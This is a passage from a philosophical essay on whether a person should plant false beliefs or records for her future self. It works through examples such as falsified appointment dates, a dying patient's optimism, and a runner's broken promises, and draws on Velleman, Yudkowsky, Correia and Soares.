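Expecting to regret a plan is not always a reason to abandon it. In another of Hinchman's examples, a woman is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents. She plans to spend a week with them first, to show them how much she loves them. She knows that she will later regret the visit, but this does not make her plan unstable or give her a reason to cancel it. The approval that a past self expects for a planted illusion calls for the same caution, because if the trick works, her later self will never know about it and so will not regret it. A fairer test is whether she would regret having trusted her past self if she found out everything.

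### The case for a rule against planting

Some people will conclude that they should never mislead their future selves. This rule would be easy to defend if nobody could make sense of her own conduct while planting an illusion. J. David Velleman argues something similar about deceiving other people. Someone who promises to cooperate while planning to cheat cannot form a stable picture of her plan from her victim's point of view. Once she imagines the victim seeing through it, she has to imagine abandoning it, and then the deception might work after all. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, replies that she can look at the plan from an accomplice's point of view instead. Mary could explain her trick to a friend, who would understand it perfectly, so the case for a rule has to rest on what the trick does to her later self.

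A better argument starts from the damage planted traces do to honest ones. Suppose that over several years Mary records 50 meetings she dreads, and writes a false date for five of them. If she remembers the habit but not which entries are false, she will have to call about all 50. At five minutes a call, that takes more than four hours, and she will learn the true dates of the five meetings she had hoped to miss. If she doesn't remember the habit, she will rely on all 50 entries more than she should. She might have this problem even before falsifying anything, if she was already willing to do it.

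If she doesn't mind the dentist, her entries for dental appointments are as reliable as ever. But by September she may have forgotten which appointments she dreaded in June, and then she can't tell which entries are unreliable. That is a reason for a rule that covers more entries than the argument would otherwise support.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Doublethink*, offers a different argument against choosing when to be biased. To know whether a bias will help her, a person has to know what it will lead her to do and what will result. She can find this out only by looking at the matter without the bias, and by then it is too late to deceive herself. If she chooses the bias without looking, she does not know what she is choosing. Yudkowsky's example is a driver who enjoys overrating his skill, doesn't wear a seat belt, and then crashes.

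This argument still applies to Mary, even though she sees the truth before she plants the falsehood and forgets, because she sees only the truth as it stands in June. If the organiser adds the future of Mary's own job to the agenda in August, the false date will still keep her away. If she had honestly decided not to attend, she could have changed her mind. Yudkowsky also overlooks people who know how a bias generally works out but not how it will work out for them. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, for example, some people with weak willpower do better on average if they forget bad news. Knowing this makes their choice better informed, though the bias may still harm them.

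Self-deception also does harm in more ordinary ways. Correia points out that Carlos, the learner driver who persuades himself that he will pass his test, gains a little confidence but may stop practising. Correia cites research on cancer patients whose excessive optimism can stop them from seeking treatment when alarming symptoms return. Self-deception may harm other people too. W. K. Clifford's shipowner suspected that his ship was unsafe, persuaded himself that Providence would protect the passengers, and let it sail.

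### Illusions that seem to help

The hardest case for the rule is a dying patient who persuades herself she will recover. Her belief may spare her fear, help her bear her treatment and make her last months happier. Correia thinks false beliefs usually frustrate people's aims, but concedes that the patient may be an exception because she has no long-term interests to protect.

She still has some decisions to make. She may have to choose between a painful treatment and a few good weeks at home, and she may want to make a will or say goodbye to her brother. A false belief that she will recover could lead her to get all of these wrong. She can have part of the comfort without the belief by asking her doctor to discuss the prognosis only with her daughter. She then lacks some evidence but has no false evidence, and her daughter can speak up when a decision depends on the truth.

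The runner's case is less serious and more puzzling. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes a man who gets through the pain of a run by swearing to stop at the next lamppost. When he reaches it, he picks another stopping point, and so on until he finishes. It is unclear how he can still believe himself. If he began with no idea how often he keeps such promises and has broken twenty in a row, one standard rule of estimation gives him only a 1 in 22 chance of stopping at the next lamppost.

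Perhaps the runner doesn't believe his promise to stop, and it only helps him think about the next fifty metres instead of the next five kilometres. He could get the same help honestly by saying, "I'll run to the lamppost and decide there." If he does believe it, breaking it gives him a reason to distrust the next one. The essay draws here on George Ainslie's account of an alcoholic who plans one last binge and sobriety from tomorrow. By drinking today, the alcoholic gives himself evidence that he will drink tomorrow, which makes his promise harder to believe. The runner is luckier, because each broken promise is evidence that he will keep going. But breaking these promises also makes him a bad judge of his own promises to stop, and he may need to rely on one if he injures his knee.

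Nate Soares (2014) goes further in *The Dark Arts of Rationality* and defends keeping a belief that he knows to be false, that nothing is beyond his grasp, because it helps him persist with hard problems. He tries to keep this belief separate from the rest of his thinking, and he warns that such techniques are dangerous. If this works, it counters Yudkowsky's claim that it is too late for self-deception once a person has seen the truth.

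Soares does not need to forget anything, so no later self has to rely on a trace without knowing where it came from. The danger is that the belief may affect decisions it was meant to be kept away from. A man who tells himself at his desk that nothing is beyond his grasp may still half believe it when he agrees to a deadline. He would also have trouble noticing this, because he would be judging the deadline with the confidence he has cultivated. His own report that the technique does no harm is therefore weak evidence, and a record of how often he meets the deadlines he accepts would be better.

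### Exceptions on the record

A person could try to keep the rule but allow a few exceptions, if she writes them down where her later self will find them. But a clear note usually dispels the illusion. If Mary writes "some of these dates are false" on the cover of her appointment book, she will telephone the organisers to check. If she hides the note, she has not recorded the exception openly.

She can record what kind of claim to distrust without identifying which claims are false. Suppose the patient tells her doctor to describe every scan as encouraging, whatever it shows, and to be truthful about everything else. Because she remembers this arrangement, she can still trust what he tells her about her medicines, but she learns nothing from his reports on the scans. She avoids hearing about the bad scans, but she also can't learn from him that a scan is good. If she finds his reports soothing,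 it is because she likes to hear them or because she has stopped thinking about the arrangement.

Some planned ignorance has no such drawback. A woman who wants to know whether a medicine helps her headaches can ask a pharmacist to fill half of her capsules for the month with an inactive powder and keep the list of which are which in a sealed envelope. Each morning she is 50 per cent confident that her capsule contains the medicine, which is what her evidence supports. The plan keeps her from knowing what she takes without making her believe anything false, and the pharmacist can open the envelope if she falls ill.

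So an open record can keep an exception from casting doubt on other kinds of trace, but the later self still has to discount traces of the kind it covers. The safest exceptions affect her attention or mood instead of her beliefs, or leave the truth with someone who can tell her when it matters. The detective who shielded Green could not have used either approach, because his plan required that neither he nor the court find out the truth.

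Mary hardly needs an exception. She can decline the invitation in June or ask a colleague to go in her place. If she is afraid she will give in when the organiser presses her, she can book a holiday for that week. Correia recommends such precommitments as a defence against bias. Ferrero would count the holiday as a form of manipulation, because it gives her a reason to stay away that is unrelated to the merits of the meeting. But in September she will know the date of the meeting and why she is missing it, and she can still cancel the holiday.
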